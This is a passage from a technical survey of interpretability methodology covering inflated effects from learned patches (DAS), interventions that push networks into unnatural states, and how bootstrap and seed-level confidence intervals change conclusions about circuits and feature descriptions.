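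When trained with cross-entropy, DAS produced an effect larger than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.6 and 3.0 times the total effect. When DAS was instead trained with squared error to match each pair's total effect, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

A method trained to produce an effect of a given size can be expected to produce it. If the same method can report either the total effect or three times that, depending on its objective, the size of a learned effect doesn't measure what the network does. Reaching the target also doesn't show that the method found the right direction.

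The geometry also predicts how large the excess can become. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3 in the formula. Angles measured before training predicted the largest achievable effect with a median error of 2% to 6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which caps its logits and so responds less linearly.

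CausalGym's pairs of singular and plural subjects often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators", and the new noun might counteract the change in output. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this explains the excess by using pairs that change only the number. The excess did not shrink. The medians ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, but not every other feature that might accompany a plural.

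A single site inside the network usually carries only part of the total effect, so the reference has to be measured. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect. Most of those changes were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

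In one example, the base input to Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the counterfactual input replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. At "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state produces 9% of the total effect, while patching along the DAS direction produces 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their values from the base input, the DAS effect also fell to 9%. The learned patch evidently works mostly by making later tokens attend more to "cherished", which patching the whole state doesn't do.

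Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess and only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. Training DAS to match the total effect didn't prevent an excess inside the network, because most sites don't carry the total effect. Training it to match whole-state patching at the same site removed most of the excess.

### CausalGym's ranking revisited

CausalGym's published tables include scores for whole-state patching, so Tanyel and Ayvaz could divide every method's score by the whole-state patching score. The table gives the median ratio over the 29 tasks for three of the nine model sizes.

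| Method | 14 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.06 | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Difference in means | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| *k*-means | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| PCA | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

At every size, the median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1. As the theory predicts, only DAS consistently exceeds the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and counterfactual inputs. The swap makes no difference on ten tasks, where both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the patched word. On the other 19, some or all training pairs differ in length up to that word, and the code patches the wrong token for those pairs.

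They corrected the code and reran those 19 tasks on five models with up to 410 million parameters. The difference in means rose from 0.58–0.78 times whole-state patching to 0.96–0.98 times, and the probes also came close to 1. PCA and *k*-means stayed low. Retrained DAS still beat every other method on every task, at 1.9 to 3.7 times whole-state patching. The published ranking therefore understates how well the probes and the difference in means work, but the error doesn't explain DAS's lead.

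Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS outperforms whole-state patching because it finds better sites. They rebuilt the results for six models and measured whole-state patching at the sites where DAS did best. Whole-state patching was about as effective there as at its own best sites, so essentially the whole gap is excess.

The comparison supports some of CausalGym's other conclusions. In the task about "any", whole-state patching confirms that the effect of the negation moves from "No" to later words. But in layers 6 to 8 of the billion-parameter model, DAS also reports an effect at "No" that is larger than the total effect, while whole-state patching there produces at most 6% of the total. Freezing attention removes nearly all of this extra effect. A researcher with only the DAS results might conclude that the network was still using the negation at "No".

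The sentiment direction that scored 109.8% may not score higher than the whole state. Rerunning the original code with three training seeds gave an average of 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%.

### What accuracy hides

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only whether the patched output is correct, so it can hide the fact that a learned patch has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Suppose the log odds of the counterfactual answer are −3 on the base input. If the whole-state patch adds 6 and the learned patch adds 12, both make the answer correct. If they add 2 and 4 instead, only the learned patch succeeds, and its excess effect looks like better localisation.

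Tanyel and Ayvaz found both patterns. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases with an excess at the final state. In another 317, both methods were right on every pair. The accuracy scores in MIB and RAVEL can therefore have this problem too.

Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only where the high-level causal model predicts the counterfactual input's own answer. In MIB's test for the position of an answer, the correct output can differ from the answers to both inputs. A patch that isolates position should score higher than whole-state patching there, so DAS's lead isn't evidence of inflation. In the test for the letter, the correct output is always the counterfactual answer, so some of DAS's lead could be inflation, but the published accuracies aren't enough to determine how much.

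### A reference for every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps when reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, patch the site both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger effect that the site adds.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
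3. If only the learned effect is clearly above zero, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. For the film review, the results are as follows, as multiples of the total effect:

| Site | DAS | Whole-state patching | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
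| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| final state | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At the final state, freezing attention changes nothing, because no attention follows. The excess there comes entirely from the geometry.

The check needs no training and takes at most five patched runs for each test pair, but it misses effects that the network produces only through three or more parts of a sentence together. It also compares only sizes, so a direction with a ratio of 1 can still be the wrong one.

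### The subspace illusion

Patching along a learned direction can have a plausible effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when the direction is the sum of two others, neither of which changes the output when patched alone. One is a disconnected direction, whose value differs between the two inputs but isn't used by anything later in the network. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. Patching along the sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the value of the dormant one, which then changes the output.

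Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. For an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching the third unit from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Using the same run to patch along the sum of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output. Judged by the output, both patches work equally well, but the second patch changes the second unit to 2, and that unit is always 0 in normal operation.

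Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. They trained DAS to find which position the repeated name had occupied, once inside an MLP block and once in the residual stream after it. The patches were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Share of answers flipped |
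|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP state slightly helps the model give the right answer, but copying only the learned direction removes almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which doesn't affect the MLP's output, eliminates most of this effect. The residual-stream direction barely depends on such a part, and further experiments supported that direction's role in the model's computation. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, a block reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so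 at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that states naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. When they removed that part from the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the genuine carrier of *x*, only 20% of the unit's effect remained.

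That figure depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues didn't rescale it and say that doing so would make the result worse, but rescaling restores the third unit's full effect. It also restores the full effect of the illusory direction, which keeps 40% without rescaling, more than the third unit does. The test can't identify the illusion in this network with or without rescaling, so their conclusion holds even though part of their reasoning is wrong. The network is an extreme case because its output is a single number. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where it clearly separates the two learned directions.

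Wu and colleagues also regard a flip rate of at most 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Makelov and colleagues argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Wu and colleagues add that a well-supported example would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure, meaning something the network could do.

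The two sides are partly answering different questions. The MLP direction shows what the network can be made to do, but the −8% from copying this MLP block's whole state is stronger evidence about whether the block passes on the name's position in normal operation.

The size of an effect doesn't always show whether a direction is illusory. In the copying network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the ratio of the two effects is 1. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state, even though other evidence supports that direction.

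### States that the network never produces

Patching can put the network into states that no input produces, and a dormant direction is one case of this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Patching enough pairs will produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

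Grant and colleagues then compared natural and patched states for three methods: adding a difference in means, replacing states with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. In all three, the patched states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

Such divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect later layers. It is more serious if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They built a small circuit that recognises class A when the sum of three units is positive. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or second unit. Adding the difference in means to one class B state made the circuit output "A" as intended, which supported the hypothesis, but only the third unit was active, and no natural input activates that unit.

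A patch can also appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so testing in a single context would miss this dependence. Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the circuit and showed that the same patched state led to class A at low values of the signal and class C at higher ones, within a range where natural states would not produce C.

Their remedy is to give DAS a second target. For each patched state **ĥ**, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have. Training then penalises the distance from this average, **h**<sub>CL</sub>:

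$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{2}\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{CL}}\|}\right)$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving the new term a small weight ε brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained only on a version of the term restricted to the relevant subspaces. The distance between the patched and natural distributions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training data.

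Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Aiming at an average can also fail, because if the natural states form a ring, their average lies in the empty middle. A patch can also activate a hidden pathway without moving a state unusually far. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch along a single direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state does.

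### When the featurizer can be anything

The learned patches so far have mostly used straight directions. A non-linear featurizer can also bend the space before the swap and undo the bending afterwards. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, without limits on this bending, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, for all interventions that use values produced by real inputs. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

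1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a featurizer that works like a lookup table. It gives every natural state a unique code in each new coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the input. Swapping a coordinate between two runs then produces a combination of codes that no natural state has. The featurizer can map that combination to any unused state, and the proof uses one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. In the addition example, such a featurizer could make a network that adds without a carry appear to use one.

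Unlike the theorem, the experiments include networks that can't do the task. With a flexible featurizer, a network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. For indirect object identification, featurizers achieved near-perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer achieved near-perfect IIA throughout training. With the rotations used in ordinary DAS, IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

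A perfect featurizer may exist without being learnable. IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with a non-linear featurizer, probably because the featurizer wasn't powerful enough. In the name task, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, so the featurizer had evidently learned something specific to the training names.

In the 2025 shared task, non-linear extensions of DAS raised IIA on city attributes by up to 12 points. Given the results above, this gain alone isn't evidence of better localisation, because a more flexible featurizer may score higher whether or not it describes the network better. The gain could still reflect better localisation, since the tanh version is far more restricted than the featurizers in the theorem. It also gained nothing on the carry, so it can't fit every variable.

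The gain would be more convincing if it also held for cities absent from training and disappeared in a network with random weights. Comparing the featurizers with whole-state patching would also help, but only on city pairs where the answer should change.

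## What should be resampled, and how wide are the intervals?

A benchmark score usually comes from one set of test pairs, one trained copy of the method and one copy of the network. Changing any of these would change the score. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, and its width depends heavily on which parts of the experiment they repeat or redraw.

### What can vary

The table lists the main sources of variation, using a search for the carry with DAS as the example.

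| Source of variation | What a repeat would change |
|---|---|
| Test pairs | the sums used to test the patch |
| Fitting data | the sums used to train the rotation |
| Method's seed | the rotation's random starting point |
| Model's training seed | the network, trained again from new random weights |
| Task | addition, replaced by subtraction or something else |
| Model | Llama, replaced by Gemma or another model |

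An interval reflects only the variation in what the researcher resampled. If a researcher redraws only the test pairs, the interval shows how much the score of this rotation in this network might change on other sums. It doesn't show whether a second run of DAS would find an equally good rotation, or whether a retrained network would contain one.

Most researchers can't afford to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model five times, so their conclusions apply to one trained copy. Redrawing the fitting data is much cheaper, and it can change which circuit a method finds as well as its score, as the next section describes.

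### The percentile bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap estimates an interval from data the researcher already has. For one run with *n* test examples, it has five steps:

1. Record whether each example passes.
2. Draw *n* examples from this set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the score on the new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
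5. Sort the 10,000 scores and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The interval is the range that remains.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the size of the test set. Arad and colleagues list 1,188 public test examples for MIB's easy science questions, so a method that passes 90% of them would have an interval of about 0.88 to 0.92. On the simple multiple-choice task, which has 50 examples, the same pass rate would give an interval of about 0.82 to 0.98. Drawing more resamples makes the ends of the interval more stable but doesn't narrow it, because it adds no data.

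The resampled examples also have to be independent. For indirect object identification, MIB's variable track uses three kinds of counterfactual input for each sentence. A sentence that is unusually hard for the network could fail with all three, so a researcher should resample whole sentences, keeping each one together with all its counterfactuals.

### Runs first, then examples

A nested bootstrap also covers variation between runs. A run is one complete repeat of whatever the seed governs, such as training a network and then applying the method to it. With five runs, the procedure is:

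1. Draw five runs from the five with replacement.
2. Within each drawn run, draw its test examples with replacement and compute the run's score.
3. Average the five scores.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Step 2 assumes that each run has its own test examples. If all the runs share one test set, the researcher should draw one set of examples per repeat and use it for all five runs. Drawing separately for each run would treat a hard question as five unrelated questions and make the interval too narrow.

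To compare two methods, the researcher applies the same steps to the difference between their scores on each example, so both methods are always scored on the same runs and examples.

### Two methods and five seeds

Suppose that five seeds each produce a newly trained network, and that methods A and B are both applied to all five. The scores are invented:

| Model's training seed | Method A | Method B | Difference |
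|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

Some networks are easier than others for both methods. A paired analysis removes this shared variation by using only the differences. Their standard deviation *s*<sub>d</sub> is 0.0158, so the paired 95% t-interval over *R* = 5 seeds is

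$$\bar d\pm t_{0.975,\,R-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{R}}=0.03\pm 2.776\times\frac{0.0158}{\sqrt5}\approx 0.010\ \text{to}\ 0.050$$

An unpaired analysis treats the scores as coming from ten unrelated networks. The standard deviations are then 0.053 for A and 0.048 for B, and the interval is

$$0.03\pm 2.306\times\sqrt{\frac{0.053^2+0.048^2}{5}}\approx -0.04\ \text{to}\ 0.10$$

The paired interval is about a quarter as wide as the unpaired one, although both use the same ten numbers. Pairing helps only when the seed changes something that affects both methods, such as the network or the fitting data. If the seed sets only each method's random starting point, A's result for seed 3 may be unrelated to B's result for seed 3.

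An exact sign-flip test makes weaker assumptions. If the methods were equally good and the differences were symmetric around zero, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Five differences have 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 sign patterns. The observed pattern, with every difference positive, gives the largest possible mean, and the reverse pattern is equally extreme. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, the smallest this test can give with five seeds. With six seeds, the minimum is 0.031.

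The t-interval excludes zero because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, five differences so close together would rarely average 0.03 if the true mean were zero (p ≈ 0.013). But five values are too few to check the assumption. Suppose method A breaks down on one network in ten, scoring 0.30 below B there and an average of 0.03 above B on the rest. Its true average would be slightly below B's, but 59% of five-network samples would include no breakdown.

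A percentile bootstrap of the five differences gives 0.018 to 0.042, which is about 60% as wide as the paired t-interval. It is too narrow for two reasons. First, a small sample tends to be less spread out than the population it comes from, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for this. Second, the bootstrap interval's ends lie about two standard errors from the mean, whereas the t-interval uses 2.776 to allow for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from five values. Even if the differences followed a normal distribution, the bootstrap interval would miss the true difference about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

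The bootstrap also can't produce a mean outside the range of the observed differences, so its interval excludes zero whenever all five differences have the same sign. This happens one time in 16 when the methods are equally good. The nested bootstrap has the same weakness because its first step also draws from five runs. With so few runs, it is better to show the individual differences and report the t-interval together with its assumption.

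Researchers should also choose the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until an ordinary interval excludes zero produces too many false positives. A later section describes intervals that allow for checking the results repeatedly.

### More examples or more runs?

When all runs share a test set, the standard error of an average score is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{s_{\text{ex}}^2}{n}}$$

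where *s*<sub>run</sub> is the standard deviation between runs and *s*<sub>ex</sub> the standard deviation between examples. For method A, *s*<sub>run</sub> is 0.053. With a pass rate of 0.80, *s*<sub>ex</sub> is 0.4.

Five runs and 1,000 examples give a standard error of 0.027. Using 100,000 examples would lower it only to 0.024, but using 20 runs with 1,000 examples would lower it to 0.017. A bootstrap over examples alone captures only the variance from sampling examples, which is very small for large test sets.

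Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, measured this gap for heatmaps that explain a network's prediction of where a person is looking. The network outputs three numbers, and a fixed step turns them into a direction. The usual heatmap explains the sum of the three numbers, while a new version explains the direction. To score a heatmap, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest and measured how many degrees the predicted gaze moved.

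They trained the network with five seeds and tested each copy on the same 2,996 images. The table gives the new heatmap's advantage in degrees. The seed-level intervals are t-intervals calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Share of pixels deleted | Mean advantage | 95% interval, resampling images | 95% interval, over training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.97 | 1.88 to 2.07 | 1.39 to 2.55 |
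| 40% | 1.72 | 1.59 to 1.86 | 1.00 to 2.44 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.98 | −0.17 to 1.91 |
| 80% | −0.48 | −0.53 to −0.42 | −1.65 to 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.35 | −0.39 to −0.32 | −1.44 to 0.74 |

At 10% deletion, the seed-level interval is about six times as wide as the image-level one, but both support the new heatmap. At 60%, 80% and 90%, the conclusion depends on whether images or seeds are resampled. The image-level intervals show a clear advantage for the new heatmap at 60% and for the old one at 80% and 90%, while the seed-level intervals include zero at all three levels.

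The same thing happened with a larger network that predicts the orientation of objects. The new heatmap was better by 7.54 degrees on average, with an image-level interval of 7.22 to 7.86. But it was worse on one of the five seeds, and the seed-level test gave p = 0.094.

Using only one trained network can also exaggerate an effect. Bin Zaqy and Bent first measured an average improvement of 23% on a single gaze network. In the five copies they trained afterwards, the improvement ranged from 5.2% to 22.5%.

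All the gaze images in this comparison show the same person, so neither interval covers variation between people. A researcher would need to resample people to find out whether the advantage holds for others.

### When the test items share models

Sometimes the units overlap. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, 2026) tested whether a direction found in one language model, such as one that makes the model refuse requests, works in another. They learned a linear map from the first model's states to the second's, applied it to the direction, and measured the mapped direction's effect as a share of the effect of the second model's own direction.

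Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in 20 of them, ten times as the source and ten times as the target. One unusual model therefore affects almost a fifth of the data. To account for this, Armstrong and colleagues drew models with replacement and weighted each pair by how often its two models were drawn. Their intervals were two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent units, treating the pairs as independent is like claiming four to nine times as many units as there were.

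The width of an interval can affect the conclusion. With the map trained only on ordinary questions, a direction for picking correct answers recovered 16% of the possible gain on a set of science questions, with an interval of −23% to 46%. An interval half or a third as wide might have excluded zero.

Even resampling models may not be enough, because nine of the 11 come from three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), and models in one family probably resemble each other more than models chosen at random. Armstrong and colleagues ran their main experiments with five seeds. For each seed, they redrew the prompts that define the direction, the extra prompts used to train the map, the general training data and the random control directions. They kept the evaluation prompts the same, so the intervals don't show how much the results would change with new prompts.

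### Where the variation in feature descriptions comes from

Automated scores for SAE features have more sources of variation than most. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another then uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied five parts of this procedure and estimated how much each contributed to the variation in four scores:

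- *Simulation* measures how well the second model predicts the strength of the feature's activation.
- *Detection* measures how well it tells texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- *Fuzzing* measures how well it judges whether highlighted tokens match the description.
- *Purity* measures whether the feature is strongly active only on texts that fit the description.

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. All figures are percentages.

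| Score | Source of the texts | Random draw of texts | Model that writes the description | Wording of the description | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Researchers usually want to compare SAE designs, but the design accounts for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight cases. About half or more of the variation in simulation and purity comes from the random draw, which carries no information about the SAE.

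For one feature in Pythia, five draws of texts led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Agreement between descriptions therefore doesn't show that the scores are stable.

The draw can also change the average for a whole SAE. Over four draws, the average simulation score in Pythia ranged from 0.08 to 0.52, a gap of almost two standard deviations of the feature scores. The largest gap between two SAE designs on this score was 0.44 standard deviations. A researcher who used a different draw for each design could easily rank them in the wrong order.

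Average detection scores were much steadier, between 0.61 and 0.63 over the same draws, although individual features' scores changed a lot. This fits Chanin's finding that an SAE's average score for feature descriptions varied by only 0.5% over five evaluation seeds. Noise in individual features largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of them, but it still matters when picking the ten best-described features.

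The percentages depend on which alternatives van der Ben and colleagues chose. They compared only three SAE designs. Their texts ranged from web pages to computer code, which probably increased the share attributed to text source. A feature may also score differently on code because it really behaves differently there. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out the stable differences between features.

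The rule about resampling also applies to their intervals. For simulation in Pythia, the interval for the share for the model that writes the description is 4% to 7%, but they compared only two such models. Two models give very little information about how much a third would differ, so the interval can't cover the choice of model in general.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw as a default check, because it is the easiest part to repeat and often the least stable. Researchers comparing SAE designs could also use the same draws for each design and analyse the paired differences.

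### Do MIB's scores have intervals?

Mueller and colleagues average the scores of MIB's random circuits over three seeds, which determine only the random importance scores of the connections. Their main results tables for both tracks give the real methods' scores without intervals. The numbers in parentheses in the variable track are the best layer's scores, not a measure of uncertainty. The main circuit tables for the 2025 shared task don't have intervals either.

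Readers can still use the published scores to check whether a method's lead is consistent across tasks and models. For example, Mueller and colleagues judged a refined version of attribution patching, which adds steps between the two inputs, best on average on both CPR and CMD. On CPR, it did better than plain attribution patching on all 11 model–task pairs, by 0.05 to 1.91. Because all 11 differences have the same sign, a sign-flip test gives p = 2/2048, or about 0.001.

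On CMD, the refined version did better on four pairs and worse on three, and the other four were tied to two decimals. The same test gives p ≈ 0.8. The refined version's average CMD was slightly better (0.068 against 0.075), but plain attribution patching would be ahead without one pair, indirect object identification in Qwen. These scores support the refined version over the plain one for finding components that help the model, but not for finding components that imitate the full model.

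Even the CPR result is less certain than p = 0.001 suggests, because the 11 pairs come from only four models, and five of them are Llama tasks. If we average the differences within each model, the refined version leads in all four, but a sign-flip test on four differences can't give a p-value below 0.125. More test examples or method seeds wouldn't change that limit. The test would need at least six models to reach the 5% level.

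### What more seeds cannot fix

Repeating an experiment reduces random error but leaves any error that is the same in every run. If the true effect is δ, the shared error is *b* and the standard deviation between runs is *s*, then the t-statistic over *R* runs is roughly

$$t\approx\frac{\delta+b}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

As the researcher adds runs, the interval narrows around δ + *b*. Even when δ is zero, *t* grows and the p-value becomes tiny. Pairing doesn't remove *b* if it is part of every difference.

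In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened in their own work. They trained small networks to predict the next values of several time series, then used the weights to infer which series influence which others. Extra data from interventions on the series seemed to help this method more than it helped a standard regression method. With 20 seeds, the advantage was significant in all 12 settings, at p < 0.00001.

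But the data with interventions also contained more time steps. Lade and colleagues added a control with the same total amount of ordinary data and found that roughly 60% of the reported advantage came from the larger sample. The effect had been the same with five seeds as with 20, and the cause could not be found at either count because every run had the same imbalance in sample size.

Two further controls removed most of the remaining support for the original claim. The interventions had replaced a series with fresh random noise at every step. When Lade and colleagues instead held the series at a constant value, the standard kind of intervention, the advantage was significant in only 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002 in AUROC. They also applied the size-matched comparison to Granger causality, a classical statistical method. It too benefited from the random-noise interventions, and with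 30 series its gain of 0.095 was larger than any gain of the network method.

This study concerns time series, but comparisons of interpretability methods can have the same problem. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples than they used for the faster methods, so its poor scores may partly reflect the smaller sample. Rerunning every method with 20 seeds and the same number of examples for each method as before would give a more precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't explain it. Running attribution patching on the smaller set used for exact patching would show how much of the gap comes from sample size.

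Running more seeds can't correct errors in the answer key either. In Lade and colleagues' test on climate records, the key at first included two connections between a pair of series. Neither connection was causal, because both series measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. After they removed the two connections, Granger causality fell from first to last among six methods, and the network method rose from fourth to first. Over five training seeds, the network method's corrected score was 0.820 with a standard deviation of only 0.021, but that score measures agreement with a key that has just three correct connections.

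## Do discovered circuits survive new data and other analysis choices?

Repeating an experiment can change which circuit a method finds as well as the circuit's score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this change by treating the circuit as an estimate computed from a sample. On this view, circuit discovery has three steps:

1. Score every connection on every example.
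2. Average each connection's scores over the sample.
3. Keep the connections whose average is above a cut-off.

If *S*(*e*, *b*, *c*) is the score of connection *e* on base input *b* and counterfactual input *c*, a sample of *n* pairs and a cut-off *t* give the circuit

$$\hat\mu_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(e,b_i,c_i),\qquad \mathcal{C}=\{e:|\hat\mu_e|\ge t\}$$

Even a slight difference in the averages between samples can change which connections pass the cut-off, and so change the circuit. Suppose the cut-off is 0.050 and two connections average 0.051 and 0.049. On another sample they might average 0.049 and 0.051, and the circuit would then include the second connection instead of the first.

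In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was often about half the mean, and with plain attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. The paper concludes that this noise makes it hard to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample, but averaging removes much of the noise. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 examples has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. An error this small matters only for connections near the cut-off, so a circuit's stability depends largely on how many connections have scores in that range.

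### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of how much two circuits have in common is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(\mathcal{C}_1,\mathcal{C}_2)=\frac{|\mathcal{C}_1\cap\mathcal{C}_2|}{|\mathcal{C}_1\cup\mathcal{C}_2|}$$

If one circuit has connections 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other has 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six distinct connections, so the index is 0.33. Two circuits of equal size need to share 89% of their connections to reach 0.8. When the sizes differ, the index cannot reach 1. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 100 scores 0.1.

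### New data with the same settings

The paper's main experiment used the refined version of attribution patching on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The experiment drew 100 bootstrap samples, used each to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits in pairs. It then did the same with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index.

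| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama (instructions) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama (instructions) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama (instructions) | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
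| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

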